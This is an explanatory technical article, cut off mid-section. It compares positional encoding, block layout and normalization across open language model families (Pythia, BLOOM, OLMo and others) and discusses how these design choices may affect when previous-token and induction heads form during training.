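# How positional encoding, parallel blocks and normalization differ between open model families, and what this does to when circuits form

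## The open model families and the circuits compared across them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most developers who release a model publish only the finished network. A few also publish checkpoints, copies of the model's weights saved during training, which researchers can use to watch an internal mechanism appear. Model families with published checkpoints include Pythia from EleutherAI, BLOOM from the BigScience collaboration, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and a set of GPT-2 replications from Stanford.

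An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a phrase it has already met earlier in the same text. Suppose this circuit appears after one billion tokens of training in one model family and after three billion in another. The families differ in how they encode word order, how they arrange their layers and where they rescale their internal vectors, and any of these design choices might explain the delay. They also differ in their training text, in how much of it they process per step, and in how often the developers saved a copy of the model, so it is hard to tell whether architecture is the reason.

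### Inside a decoder layer

All of these models are decoder-only transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, 512 numbers long in Pythia's 70-million-parameter model and 14,336 in the largest BLOOM. The model then keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Each sublayer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it to the stream. A component in layer 9 can therefore read what a component in layer 2 wrote, which researchers call composition.

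Attention consists of several heads working side by side. At every position a head multiplies the stream vector by three trained matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The attention logit scores the query at position i against the key at position j, where d is the length of the two vectors:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one:

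a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, m), with the sum over all m ≤ i

The sum stops at i because the causal mask hides later tokens from earlier positions. Without it, the model could look up the token it has to predict. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i. The exponential makes attention selective, since a position whose logit is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times as much weight.

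The basic attention logit does not depend on token order, so developers have to supply it. GPT-2 adds learned absolute positions, one trained vector per position, to the token embedding. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so the logit depends on content and relative distance. ALiBi lowers each logit by a fixed penalty proportional to distance. NoPE uses no explicit encoding, which leaves the causal mask as the only source of order.

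Layers differ in their wiring too. In a sequential block the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, while in a parallel block both sublayers read the layer's input and neither sees the other's output. With x for the input, y for the output and N for a normalization step that brings a vector to a standard size:

sequential: h = x + Attention(N(x)), then y = h + MLP(N(h))

parallel: y = x + Attention(N(x)) + MLP(N(x))

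Both formulas use pre-norm, which normalizes a sublayer's input. Post-norm normalizes the stream after the addition, N(x + Attention(x)), and output norm normalizes only the sublayer's output before it is added, x + N(Attention(x)). Some models also normalize queries and keys just before their dot product (QK-norm), and BLOOM has an extra normalization directly after the token embedding (embedding LayerNorm).

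### Two heads that continue a repeated phrase

After the text "Mira Voss wrote that Mira", where each word is one token, a reader expects "Voss", even if they have never heard of her. The induction circuit makes the same prediction using two heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head, which attends mainly to the token one position back. At position 2, where the token is "Voss", it attends to position 1 and copies information about "Mira" into the stream. The stream at position 2 then holds both the fact that the token is "Voss" and the fact that the token before it was "Mira".

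In a later layer, the induction head acts at position 5, the second "Mira". Its query matches the keys of positions whose previous token was "Mira". The key at position 2 contains that information because of the earlier head, so its logit is high and the softmax puts most of the weight there. The value at position 2 carries the identity of "Voss". The induction head adds this to the residual stream at position 5, which raises the probability of "Voss" as the next token.

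Heads in the same layer read the same input, so the previous-token head has to sit in an earlier layer than the induction head, and a one-layer model cannot build the circuit in this form. The induction head matches on content, so it would work the same whether the first "Mira" was five tokens back or five hundred. The previous-token head depends on position, because it has to identify the token exactly one step back. If positional encoding changes when the circuit forms, the previous-token head is therefore the obvious place to look first. Trained models are messier than this example, with several heads of each type and MLPs that modify the residual stream between them.

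### Scores for heads, and the first token as a sink

To find induction heads, researchers feed the model a sequence of T random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Random tokens rule out help from grammar or common word pairs. At position i in the second copy, the same token occurred at i − T, and an induction head should attend to the token after that one. The prefix-matching score is the head's average attention to that target:

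score = (1/T) Σ a(i, i − T + 1), with the sum over i from T + 1 to 2T

A score of 1 means all the attention goes to the target. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores a little above 0.01 when T is 50. The corresponding score for a previous-token head is the average of a(i, i − 1) over ordinary or random text.

The prefix-matching score has two limitations. First, it measures where a head attends but not what it writes, so calling it an induction head also requires evidence that it raises the probability of the token it attends to. Second, when a sequence repeats every T tokens, the target is always T − 1 positions back, so a head with a fixed preference for that distance would score well without matching anything. Varying T exposes such heads, and this check needs more care in models whose position encoding uses relative distance.

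A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant to the head. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, a pattern known as the attention sink. The first token is convenient for this because the causal mask leaves it visible from every position. Sinks directly affect prefix-matching scores, because if the induction target's logit only equals the first token's, the target's weight cannot exceed one half, however good the match. A prefix-matching score can therefore rise late because the matching forms late, or because the target's logit takes time to exceed the first token's.

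A circuit's emergence point is the training step or token count at which a score for the circuit starts to rise sharply. A study has to define "sharply" in advance, for example by using the first checkpoint where the score exceeds a threshold. Two studies of the same model can report different emergence points just because they use different thresholds.

### The families side by side

The developers chose these designs mainly for training speed, stability and performance, rather than for their effect on circuits. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023, *Pythia*) used parallel blocks at every size because they train faster, although the usual advice was to avoid them below 6 billion parameters. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022, *BLOOM*) picked ALiBi because it did better than learned and rotary positions in small-scale tests, and they kept the embedding LayerNorm for stability even though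 it reduced zero-shot performance somewhat. For OLMo 2, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*) moved normalization to the sublayer outputs and added QK-norm, also for stability. Pythia's one feature meant to help interpretability is its use of separate matrices for the input embedding and the output.

In the table, batch means sequences per training step, with the product in tokens in brackets. Dashes mark cells left open.

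| Family | Position | Block | Normalization | Context; batch | Corpus | First and total public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 replications (small, medium) | learned absolute | sequential | pre-norm | 1,024; 512 (0.52M) | OpenWebText | step 0, then 10; at least 19 |
| Pythia (70M to 12B) | RoPE on a quarter of each head's dimensions | parallel | pre-norm | 2,048; 1,024 (2.10M) | the Pile, plain or deduplicated | step 0, then 1, 2, 4; 154 |
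| BLOOM 1.1B | ALiBi | sequential | pre-norm, embedding LayerNorm | 2,048; 256 (0.52M) | ROOTS | step 1,000; 8 |
| BLOOM 176B | ALiBi | sequential | pre-norm, embedding LayerNorm | 2,048; 2,048 (4.19M) | ROOTS | step 5,000; 21 |
| OLMo 1 (1B, 7B) | RoPE, base 10,000 | sequential | pre-norm without trained gain | 2,048; 2,048 (4.19M) | Dolma | –; hundreds across the release |
| OLMo-0424 and OLMo-0724 (7B) | RoPE | sequential | as OLMo 1, with clipped queries, keys and values | 4,096; – | revised mix | 0724: 4B tokens or earlier; at least 23 |
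| OLMo 2 (7B, 13B, 32B) | RoPE, base 500,000 | sequential | output norm, QK-norm | 4,096; 1,024 for 7B (4.19M), 2,048 for the others (8.39M) | OLMo 2 Mix 1124 | 7B: 1B tokens or earlier; thousands across the release |
| Olmo 3 | RoPE, base 500,000 | sequential | output norm, QK-norm | 8,192; – | – | – |
| Apertus (8B, 70B) | RoPE | sequential | pre-norm, QK-norm | 4,096; – | – | – |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | RoPE in three layers of four, NoPE in the fourth | sequential | pre-norm | 4,096; 576 (2.36M) | web, code, mathematics | – |

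A family name often covers models that differ in architecture and training. "OLMo" can mean the first release, trained on 2,048-token sequences (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024, *OLMo*), the later dated revisions (0424 and 0724) with twice the context, or OLMo 2, which has different normalization and a different rotary base. The 1B model also has a 0724 revision, so a result for "OLMo 1B" with no date could belong to either of two models. Models within one release can also differ in more than size. The first OLMo 1B uses one matrix for both input embedding and output, while the 7B uses two, and BLOOM's 176B model was trained with eight times the batch size of its 1.1B model.

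The labels for normalization also need checking. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) classes OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 as post-normalization models. But the formula in Walsh and colleagues normalizes each sublayer's output before the addition, without normalizing the residual stream itself, which makes it output norm in the terms used above. Their MLP formula, read literally, describes a parallel block, because it takes the layer's input x where a sequential block would take h. This is most likely a misprint, since the same pages list each change from earlier OLMo models and don't mention a parallel block. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025), a study of how models change during training, attributes clipped queries, keys and values to OLMo 2, but the developers' own table, which is the better authority on such points, gives clipping to OLMo-0424 and QK-norm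 to OLMo 2.

The newest models combine these components in other ways. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps most of the OLMo 2 design but limits attention to a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers. *ArchSpace* (2026) uses the Olmo 3 design at smaller sizes, with the same rotary base and reordered normalization as OLMo 2. *Apertus* (2025) combines QK-norm with ordinary pre-norm, which makes it a useful contrast to OLMo 2, where QK-norm and output norm were introduced together. SmolLM3 uses rotary positions in three of every four layers, according to Hugging Face's model card, *SmolLM3 3B*; the batch figure comes from Hugging Face's longer account, *SmolLM3*. Dating an early circuit in these models requires a checkpoint from the first few billion tokens, since a late one will show only that the circuit exists.

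### What the table allows

Training steps are not comparable across the rows. Step 1,000 comes after 0.52 billion tokens in a GPT-2 replication, 2.1 billion in Pythia, 4.2 billion in OLMo 1 and 8.4 billion in the two larger OLMo 2 models. If a circuit emerged at step 2,000 in a GPT-2 replication and at step 1,000 in Pythia, it would form later in the GPT-2 replication by steps but earlier by tokens. Neither unit is right in general, because a larger batch gives the model more text per update but fewer updates per billion tokens. Multiplying steps by the full batch size can also overstate the token count. BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022), the model card for the 176B model, lists 21 checkpoints up to step 93,000. At the full batch size, that would come to 390 billion tokens, more than the 366 billion that Le Scao and colleagues report, so part of the run must have used smaller batches.

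Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely anyone can date a circuit. If a circuit starts to form at two billion tokens, Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 place its start within a window about one billion tokens wide. For the 1.1B BLOOM, BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022) lists no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so the window is 4.7 billion tokens wide. The earliest OLMo-0724 7B checkpoint used in *Triple Phase Transitions* is from four billion tokens, when the circuit would already be forming. A plot of when the circuit was first observed would therefore show different times for the three models, even if it started to form at the same token count in all of them.

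Every pair of families in the table differs in more than one respect. Pythia and BLOOM share a context length of 2,048 and almost nothing else. OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 both use RoPE and sequential blocks, but they differ in context length, training data, rotary base and normalization. Olmo 3 is closer to OLMo 2, but its context is twice as long and most of its layers can no longer attend to distant tokens.

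The columns also leave out differences that could matter just as much. Learning-rate warm-up, during which developers raise the size of the weight updates from near zero to its peak, lasted 375 million tokens in BLOOM and about 21 billion in OLMo 1 7B. After five billion tokens, OLMo 1 7B was still training at roughly a quarter of its peak rate, while BLOOM had long passed its own peak. This alone could delay an early circuit in OLMo. BLOOM's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 250,000 entries and OLMo 1's has about 50,000, so a billion tokens is not the same amount of text in both. Walsh and colleagues also removed documents with long runs of repeated n-grams (short token sequences) from the OLMo 2 corpus, because such documents can set off spikes in the training loss. Induction heads exploit repetition, so this filter could well affect them, but whether it delays them is an open question.

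The closest thing to a matched pair is a small GPT-2 replication and a 160M Pythia model from outside the original releases. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained this Pythia model from scratch for *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, using OpenWebText and the context length and batch size of the GPT-2 replications. They ran six random seeds for 4,000 steps, about 2.1 billion tokens, and released 73 checkpoints of each. Comparing the two models rules out corpus, batch size and context length as causes of any difference. The models still differ in position encoding, block type, tokenizer and other training settings all at once, because the new Pythia model's settings follow the original Pythia where possible.

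Michaelov and colleagues also trained Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network, on the same sequences in the same order. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities that all three architectures assigned to test words correlated at 0.93 or higher. This is a reason to doubt that architecture greatly changes how word prediction develops early in training, but it is weaker evidence about circuits. Mamba has no softmax attention heads, so similar predictions cannot show that the same heads formed at the same time. The test items were also single sentences cut off at a chosen word, and text that short rarely contains anything for an induction head to repeat.

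## Rotary positions: how Pythia and OLMo heads find the previous token

Pythia and the OLMo models both use RoPE, so their previous-token heads have to find the previous token through the rotations RoPE applies to queries and keys. RoPE doesn't change the residual stream or the values, so the word "Voss" enters the first layer as the same vector at position 2 and at position 2,000. A first-layer head can therefore get word order only from the attention logit and the causal mask.

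### From a rotation to a distance

RoPE splits each query and each key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as an arrow in a plane. Take a single pair. The query's arrow has length |q| and angle α, the key's arrow has length |k| and angle β, and the pair has a fixed frequency θ, measured in radians per token (one radian is about 57 degrees). At position i, RoPE turns the query's arrow by iθ. At position j, it turns the key's arrow by jθ. Neither arrow changes length. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair contributes

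|q| |k| cos((α + iθ) − (β + jθ)) = |q| |k| cos((i − j)θ + α − β)

The positions now matter only through the distance i − j. If both tokens move 100 places to the right, both arrows turn by another 100θ, so the angle between them stays the same.

The attention logit adds up the pairs, here numbered by m:

s(i, j) = (1/√d) Σ |q_m| |k_m| cos((i − j)θ_m + α_m − β_m)

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues write the same result with matrices in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024). If R is the rotation for one step, the dot product of R^i q and R^j k equals the dot product of q and R^(j−i) k. With r rotated dimensions, the frequencies form a geometric sequence, θ_m = base^(−2(m−1)/r), which falls from 1 radian per token to roughly 1/base. The usual base is 10,000.

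The lengths and angles in the formula still depend on the two tokens, so in general the logit mixes content with distance. But suppose that a head computes nearly the same query at every position, and nearly the same key. The lengths and angles are then constants. Writing A_m for |q_m| |k_m| / √d and φ_m for α_m − β_m gives

s(i, j) ≈ Σ A_m cos((i − j)θ_m + φ_m)

This is a curve over distance that is the same for any text. A previous-token head needs the curve to peak at distance 1, which happens when φ_m = −θ_m. The query's arrow then starts θ_m behind the key's arrow, and rotation aligns the two when the key is exactly one token before the query.

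### A worked example with eight frequencies

Pythia rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions. In the 70M, 160M and 410M models, each head has 64 dimensions, so 16 rotate, in 8 pairs. Biderman and colleagues list no rotary base in their configuration table, but with the usual base of 10,000, the frequencies are 1, 0.316, 0.1, 0.0316 and so on down to 0.000316.

The table below assumes that every pair peaks at offset 1 (one token back) with the same amplitude. It gives the drop from that peak at four other offsets, in units of the amplitude. A drop of 0 means that the pair contributes as much to the attention score at that offset as at the previous token, and the largest possible drop is 2.

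| Frequency (radians per token) | Offsets 0 and 2 | Offset 7 | Offset 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| 0.316 | 0.050 | 1.321 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.175 | 1.323 |
| 0.0316 | under 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.175 |
| the four slowest together | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| all eight | 0.515 | 1.555 | 1.567 |

The fastest pair accounts for almost all of the score difference between the previous token and its neighbours. But it completes a full turn about every 6.3 tokens, so it has a false peak near offset 7, where its cosine is only 0.04 below the maximum. The 0.316 pair has turned by about 109 degrees there, which lowers the sum by 1.32. Near offset 20 both pairs are close to their maximum again, and the 0.1 pair removes the false peak that would result.

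At offset 711, the fastest pair realigns to within a ten-thousandth of a radian, so a head using only that frequency would give offsets 711 and 1 almost the same score. With all eight pairs, the sum at every offset beyond 2 is at least one full amplitude below the peak throughout Pythia's 2,048-token context. The scores closest to the peak are always those of the current token and the token two back.

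How much attention the previous token gets depends on the amplitudes A_m. If each A_m is 6, the logits of the two neighbouring positions are about 3.1 below the peak, and the softmax gives the previous token about 92% of the attention. The other 48 dimensions of the head do not rotate. If queries and keys are constant, those dimensions add the same amount to every logit, which the softmax cancels. If the keys vary, the unrotated dimensions add more to some tokens' logits than to others', regardless of distance, which blurs the previous-token pattern.

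Head size also varies within Pythia. The 2.8B model has 80-dimensional heads with 10 frequencies, the 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models have 128-dimensional heads with 16, and the 1B model has 256-dimensional heads with 32. At equal amplitude per pair, the drop to the neighbouring tokens is 0.69 with 16 frequencies and 1.08 with 32. Pythia models of different sizes can therefore differ in their frequencies as well as their number of parameters, and the 1B model differs most from the others.

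### Full rotation in OLMo

Standard RoPE rotates every dimension, and the figures here assume that OLMo uses this form. With OLMo 1's base of 10,000, a 64-dimensional head, the same size as in the Pythia example, has 32 frequencies, starting at 1, 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 radians per token. The drop from the previous token to its neighbours is 1.08, about twice the figure for a small Pythia head, because four fast pairs contribute to it, while in Pythia most of it comes from one. The fastest frequency is 1 radian per token with any base, but OLMo 2's base of 500,000 spreads the frequencies further apart, which lowers the drop to 0.84.

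These totals are a rough guide, since training can give the pairs unequal amplitudes. For example, a Pythia head could compensate with a longer query or key in its fastest-rotating pair. Either design can produce a sharp previous-token head, but by this arithmetic full rotation needs somewhat smaller weights.

Partial rotation makes a bigger difference to heads that match content. An induction head has to recognise a token at any distance, so it needs dimension pairs that hardly rotate. In the small Pythia head, 24 of the 32 pairs do not rotate at all, and one more rotates by less than a radian over the whole context. In a fully rotated head with OLMo 1's settings, only 5 of 32 pairs stay under one radian across 2,048 tokens. With OLMo 2's larger base, 11 of 32 do across 4,096 tokens. OLMo's heads can still match content, but distance interferes in more of their dimensions.

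Barbero and colleagues tested a related design in models with 2 billion parameters. They stopped rotating the dimensions with the slowest frequencies, so that heads would have some dimensions unaffected by position, and performance improved. Their variant keeps the fastest of the original frequencies, whereas Pythia fits the whole range from fast to slow into a quarter of the dimensions. The result makes it plausible that unrotated dimensions are useful, but it doesn't show that they make induction heads form sooner.

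### Fixed-offset heads in trained models

The worked example relies on queries and keys that barely change from token to token. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such queries and keys in three trained models with RoPE: Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They searched for heads that attend at a fixed offset, which appear as a diagonal line in a plot of attention weights. A head qualified if it gave an average of at least 0.1 of its attention to the token at that offset. They averaged over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, leaving out the first four positions because attention sinks there would have distorted the average.

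All three models have such heads at offsets below 5. In Qwen2.5, Cheng and colleagues show heads for offsets 0, 1 and 2. The threshold is low for a previous-token head in the sense used here, because a head that puts 10% of its attention one token back would pass. But evenly spread attention would put only about 0.15% there on prompts of that length. When random tokens replaced the text, the pattern remained and most of the heads kept more than half of their original score, as expected if attention follows a curve that depends only on distance.

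The queries and keys were also close to constant. If all of a head's queries for one prompt point the same way, the matrix formed by stacking them has rank one, meaning a single direction accounts for all of it. In each model's fixed-offset heads, the leading direction accounted on average for more than 90% of the squared size of the queries, the keys or both. The share was lower in other heads. The lengths of the vectors varied little, by at most 12% relative to their mean.

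However, the cosine formula with constant amplitudes requires both the queries and the keys to be nearly rank-one, and the finding is that at least one of them is. If the keys are constant but the queries are not, the attention peak can move as the current token changes. Cheng and colleagues found low rank in both queries and keys on these heads, so the formula is a reasonable approximation but not exact.

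Neither the residual stream nor the weight matrices have such low rank by themselves, so the constancy must come from how they combine. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, all token embeddings share a component along one direction, and the query and key matrices of these heads pick out that component, which lets the heads ignore content. Qwen2.5 achieves the same result by adding a fixed bias vector to each query and key. In the first layer's fixed-offset heads, this bias is large enough to outweigh the token's contribution.

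To see which frequencies matter, Cheng and colleagues divided Qwen2.5's 64 frequencies into fast, medium and slow bands, and did the same for the other models. They then switched off the rotation for about a tenth of all frequencies at a time, all from one band. Removing fast frequencies lowered the attention at the fixed offset in all three models. Removing medium ones had a mild effect, and removing slow ones had the least. We would expect this order from the arithmetic for Pythia, because the fast pairs separate neighbouring positions and the next ones remove nearby false peaks.

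Heads with a fixed offset can also inflate a prefix-matching score, and the risk is greater at shorter offsets. Llama3 and Qwen2.5 contain heads with long fixed offsets, such as one in Qwen2.5's first layer that favours the token 937 places back. But the average attention at these offsets is around 0.001, far too little for them to be mistaken for induction heads.

### What the training proof assumes

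Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce a previous-token head under RoPE. Their model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. It reads a list of inputs, each followed by its label, then a final input whose label it must predict. The task requires the two steps of an induction circuit. The head in layer 1 copies each input onto the label that follows it, and the head in layer 2 finds the label whose input matches the final one.

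The theorem says that the layer 1 head ends up with nearly all its attention on the previous token, and that the layer 2 head then concentrates on the matching examples. It depends on several conditions:

- Every token embedding contains the same fixed component, separate from its content.
- The frequencies acting on that component add up to something close to a single spike at one distance, while the frequencies acting on content are very slow.
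- Only the query matrices learn. The key, value and output matrices are set by hand to suit the task.
- Training has two stages. Layer 1 learns while layer 2 stays fixed, and then layer 2 learns while layer 1 stays fixed.

The first two conditions have some support in real models. Cheng and colleagues summed the cosines of the frequencies that contribute most in their three models and obtained curves with a similar spike. However, the staged training is a problem for any argument about timing, because the previous-token head is trained first in this proof and therefore forms first.

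Layer 2 also has a head start because its query matrix begins as the identity, which, given the fixed key matrix, already makes matching inputs score higher than others. So while layer 1 learns to attend one token back, a weak matching head in layer 2 can already use what layer 1 copies. A language model that starts from random weights isn't guaranteed to have such a head.

The theorem's time limits do not establish the order either. The limit for the previous-token stage grows with prompt length and, at equal learning rates, can exceed the limit for the matching stage. But both are upper limits, so either stage could be much faster in practice, and the proof does not establish which half of the circuit takes longer. It does show that RoPE together with a shared embedding component is enough for a previous-token head to form by gradient descent.

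### How Gemma divides its frequencies

Barbero and colleagues found that most of Gemma 7B makes little use of the fast frequencies, even though these are useful for attending one token back. They measured the average length of the query and key arrows at each of the 128 frequencies in the model's 256-dimensional heads, using ten Shakespeare quotations. These lengths limit how much a frequency can contribute to the logit. In every layer the slow frequencies had by far the longest arrows, and noticeable use of the fast ones appeared mainly in the first and last layers.

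The positional heads are the exceptions. Two of the sixteen heads in the first layer stand out for their use of fast frequencies, and both attend by position. Barbero and colleagues show a previous-token head in this layer, and a head in the last layer that attends to the current token and relies mostly on fast frequencies. Such heads do not show up in an average over a whole layer, so this result is compatible with the one from Cheng and colleagues.

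Fast frequencies are poorly suited to matching content, because inserting one word between two matching tokens turns the fastest arrow by another 57 degrees and greatly changes its contribution to the match. Training should therefore tend to shrink these arrows in heads that match content and keep them in the few heads that need exact positions.

Barbero and colleagues also argue against the common claim that RoPE makes attention fade with distance. The claim holds if every query and key is the same all-ones vector. But they prove that for any query and any distance, some key makes the softmax peak at that distance. And if queries and keys have independent, normally distributed random entries, the expected logit is zero at every distance. Queries and keys are close to random at the start of training, so RoPE gives an untrained head no bias towards the previous token, even though it makes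 a previous-token pattern easy to express.

### Positional and symbolic heads

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attention behaviour by what happens when the key vectors are shuffled among the earlier positions. A head is positional on a given input if the logit at each position stays the same, and symbolic if the logits move with the keys. A previous-token head is positional, while the matching step of an induction head is symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can be both only if it spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, and so does not select any of them.

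They turned these definitions into scores and tested language models from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families on 256 statements about people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one of them. In Gemma-2's 2-billion-parameter model, heads were mostly positional in early layers and mostly symbolic in late ones, which fits the order an induction circuit needs. Symbolic behaviour was associated with slow frequencies, and positional behaviour with moderately fast ones.

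The fastest frequencies scored high on both, which by the theorem means nearly even attention. This seems to conflict with the previous-token heads that Cheng and Barbero found, probably because Urrutia and colleagues averaged attention over blocks of neighbouring tokens before comparing anything. A cosine that completes a cycle every six tokens mostly averages out within a block. Their scores are therefore better suited to finding coarse positional preferences than to finding heads that attend exactly one token back.

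They also trained one-layer models with a single head and a single rotary frequency. On an index task, where the last token gives a position and the model has to return the symbol at that position, slow frequencies failed and faster ones worked. On a retrieval task, where the model has to find the one earlier item with a matching symbol, slow frequencies worked and faster ones failed. During training on the index task, the keys came to point in one direction, while the queries took a different angle for each position. The fixed-offset heads also have constant keys, but here the queries vary so that the attention peak can move.

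In another task, a symbol appears at least twice with different numbers attached, and the model has to return the latest number. This is similar to what an induction head has to do when a phrase has occurred twice before. It requires both matching the symbol and preferring recent positions. A head with one frequency failed, but a head with two succeeded when one was zero (no rotation) and the other was not too fast. Every Pythia head combines rotated and unrotated dimensions by design. A fully rotated head has to use its slowest frequencies in place of zero.

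### Which kind of head appears first

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) tracked positional and symbolic heads through training. They used a 12-layer version of GPT-J, from which Pythia took its parallel blocks, with one head per layer and a width of 128. Each of their two tasks had 480,000 sequences of 17 tokens, 432,000 of them for training, and the model was trained only to predict the final answer.

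In the number task, the last token gives the number of places the model must go back. If the token there is another number, the model jumps again, and it reaches the letter it has to return after one to four jumps. In the letter task, each token is a pair of symbols. The second symbol of the current pair is the first symbol of the next pair, so the model has to match symbols and can ignore distances. The number task needed both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task needed only symbolic ones.

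Accuracy reached its maximum only after the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. On the number task, the model learned one-jump problems first, then those with two, three and four jumps, as positional heads appeared one after another. The symbolic heads, which on this task only carry the answer to the last layer after it has been found, formed early enough not to delay learning. On the letter task, the model learned problems of all lengths at almost the same time, once a symbolic head had formed in the last layer.

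The positional heads in the number task do something much harder than attend to the previous token, so their late appearance doesn't show that positional heads are slow to form in general. They have to read a number and turn it into an offset, which requires the model to learn a separate query angle for each number from 1 to 16, while a previous-token head needs one angle for all tokens. The symbolic heads that appeared early in the same task did something easier than matching, because they only preserved what earlier layers had found. The runs show that the order in which heads form depends on what each head has to compute, but they don't directly test a fixed offset of one.

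The two mechanisms also differed on sequences longer than those in training. The model for the letter task stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850 tokens, while the model for the number task failed with almost any added length. Urrutia and colleagues trace this to the margin between the two highest logits. For a positional head with a single frequency, they prove that this margin is at most 2π²/n² at length n, because another position eventually rotates back into near alignment with the target. A symbolic head without rotation has no such limit. The false peak at offset 711 is an example of the same problem, which Pythia's slower frequencies solve for a fixed offset within the context length.

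GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar gap on one-jump versions of the tasks, without reasoning. At length 100, all three had accuracy below 0.1 on the number task and above 0.65 on the letter task. This is weak evidence about RoPE, because the developers have not published how these models encode position, and counting back through a long list could be hard for other reasons.

### A prediction about the pace of learning

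The evidence suggests that previous-token heads should form early under RoPE, but this is an inference, and none of these studies measured it in Pythia or OLMo. Such a head has little to learn. Its query and key matrices have to pick out a direction that all tokens share, set one angle between query and key in a few fast-rotating pairs, and increase the amplitude. The solution is the same for every token and position, so each training sequence pushes the weights in much the same direction. The head is also useful before any induction head exists, because the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone.

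The model has more to learn for the matching step. The induction head's query for "Mira" must match the copied trace of "Mira" and no other word's, and the same must hold across a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. This step also gets a useful training signal only from repeated text, and only after an earlier head has begun to copy previous tokens.

If this is right, previous-token scores in Pythia and OLMo should rise clearly before prefix-matching scores do, and the matching step would determine when the whole circuit forms. OLMo's extra fast frequencies would then have little effect on when induction heads appear, whereas Pythia's unrotated dimensions might have more, because they make matching easier. If both scores rise together, the prediction loses much of its support, since the previous-token head may form only once a matching head can use its output.

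## ALiBi in BLOOM: distance penalties and what each head can reach

Under RoPE, each head learns during training which distance to favor. ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases) instead biases every head toward nearer tokens, with a strength that the developers fix before training. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced the method so that a model could process texts longer than the ones it trained on.

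### The formula and the sixteen slopes

ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the attention logit:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d − m(i − j)

Here m is the head's slope and i − j is the distance in tokens. The penalty is 0 for the current token, m for the previous token, 2m for the one before it, and so on. The first term depends only on content. Like RoPE, ALiBi adds no position information to the values or the residual stream.

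In a layer with n heads, head h has the slope 2^(−8h/n). BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-1b7 have 24 layers of 16 heads, so each slope is the previous one divided by √2, and every layer uses the same 16 slopes. Press and colleagues chose this schedule by hand after trying about ten sets of slopes. They also let some models learn their slopes, but those models did not do well on texts longer than their training sequences.

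The table gives the logit penalties in nats. Each nat of penalty divides a token's attention weight by about 2.7 relative to an unpenalized token. The third column shows how much attention the previous token gets in a long text if every token has the same content score. These figures, and those in the next two subsections, are calculated from the formula, not measured in BLOOM.

| Head | Slope | Attention on previous token, equal content | Penalty at 50 tokens | Penalty at 1,000 tokens |
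|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7071 | 25.0% | 35.4 | 707 |
| 2 | 0.5000 | 23.9% | 25.0 | 500 |
| 3 | 0.3536 | 20.9% | 17.7 | 354 |
| 4 | 0.2500 | 17.2% | 12.5 | 250 |
| 5 | 0.1768 | 13.6% | 8.8 | 177 |
| 6 | 0.1250 | 10.4% | 6.3 | 125 |
| 7 | 0.0884 | 7.7% | 4.4 | 88 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 5.7% | 3.1 | 63 |
| 9 | 0.0442 | 4.1% | 2.2 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.0313 | 3.0% | 1.6 | 31 |
| 11 | 0.0221 | 2.1% | 1.1 | 22 |
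| 12 | 0.0156 | 1.5% | 0.8 | 16 |
| 13 | 0.0110 | 1.1% | 0.6 | 11 |
| 14 | 0.0078 | 0.8% | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 15 | 0.0055 | 0.5% | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 0.4% | 0.2 | 3.9 |

BLOOM's 3B and 7.1B models have 32 heads per layer. Their slopes run from 0.84 down to the same 0.0039 in smaller steps.

### BigScience's test of four encodings

BigScience chose ALiBi based on one experiment. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 1.3-billion-parameter models with different position encodings, each trained on 112 billion tokens of web text from the OSCAR corpus. Average accuracy over 27 tasks, without worked examples, was 43.70% for ALiBi, 41.71% for learned positions, 41.46% for rotary positions and 41.23% for no position encoding. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

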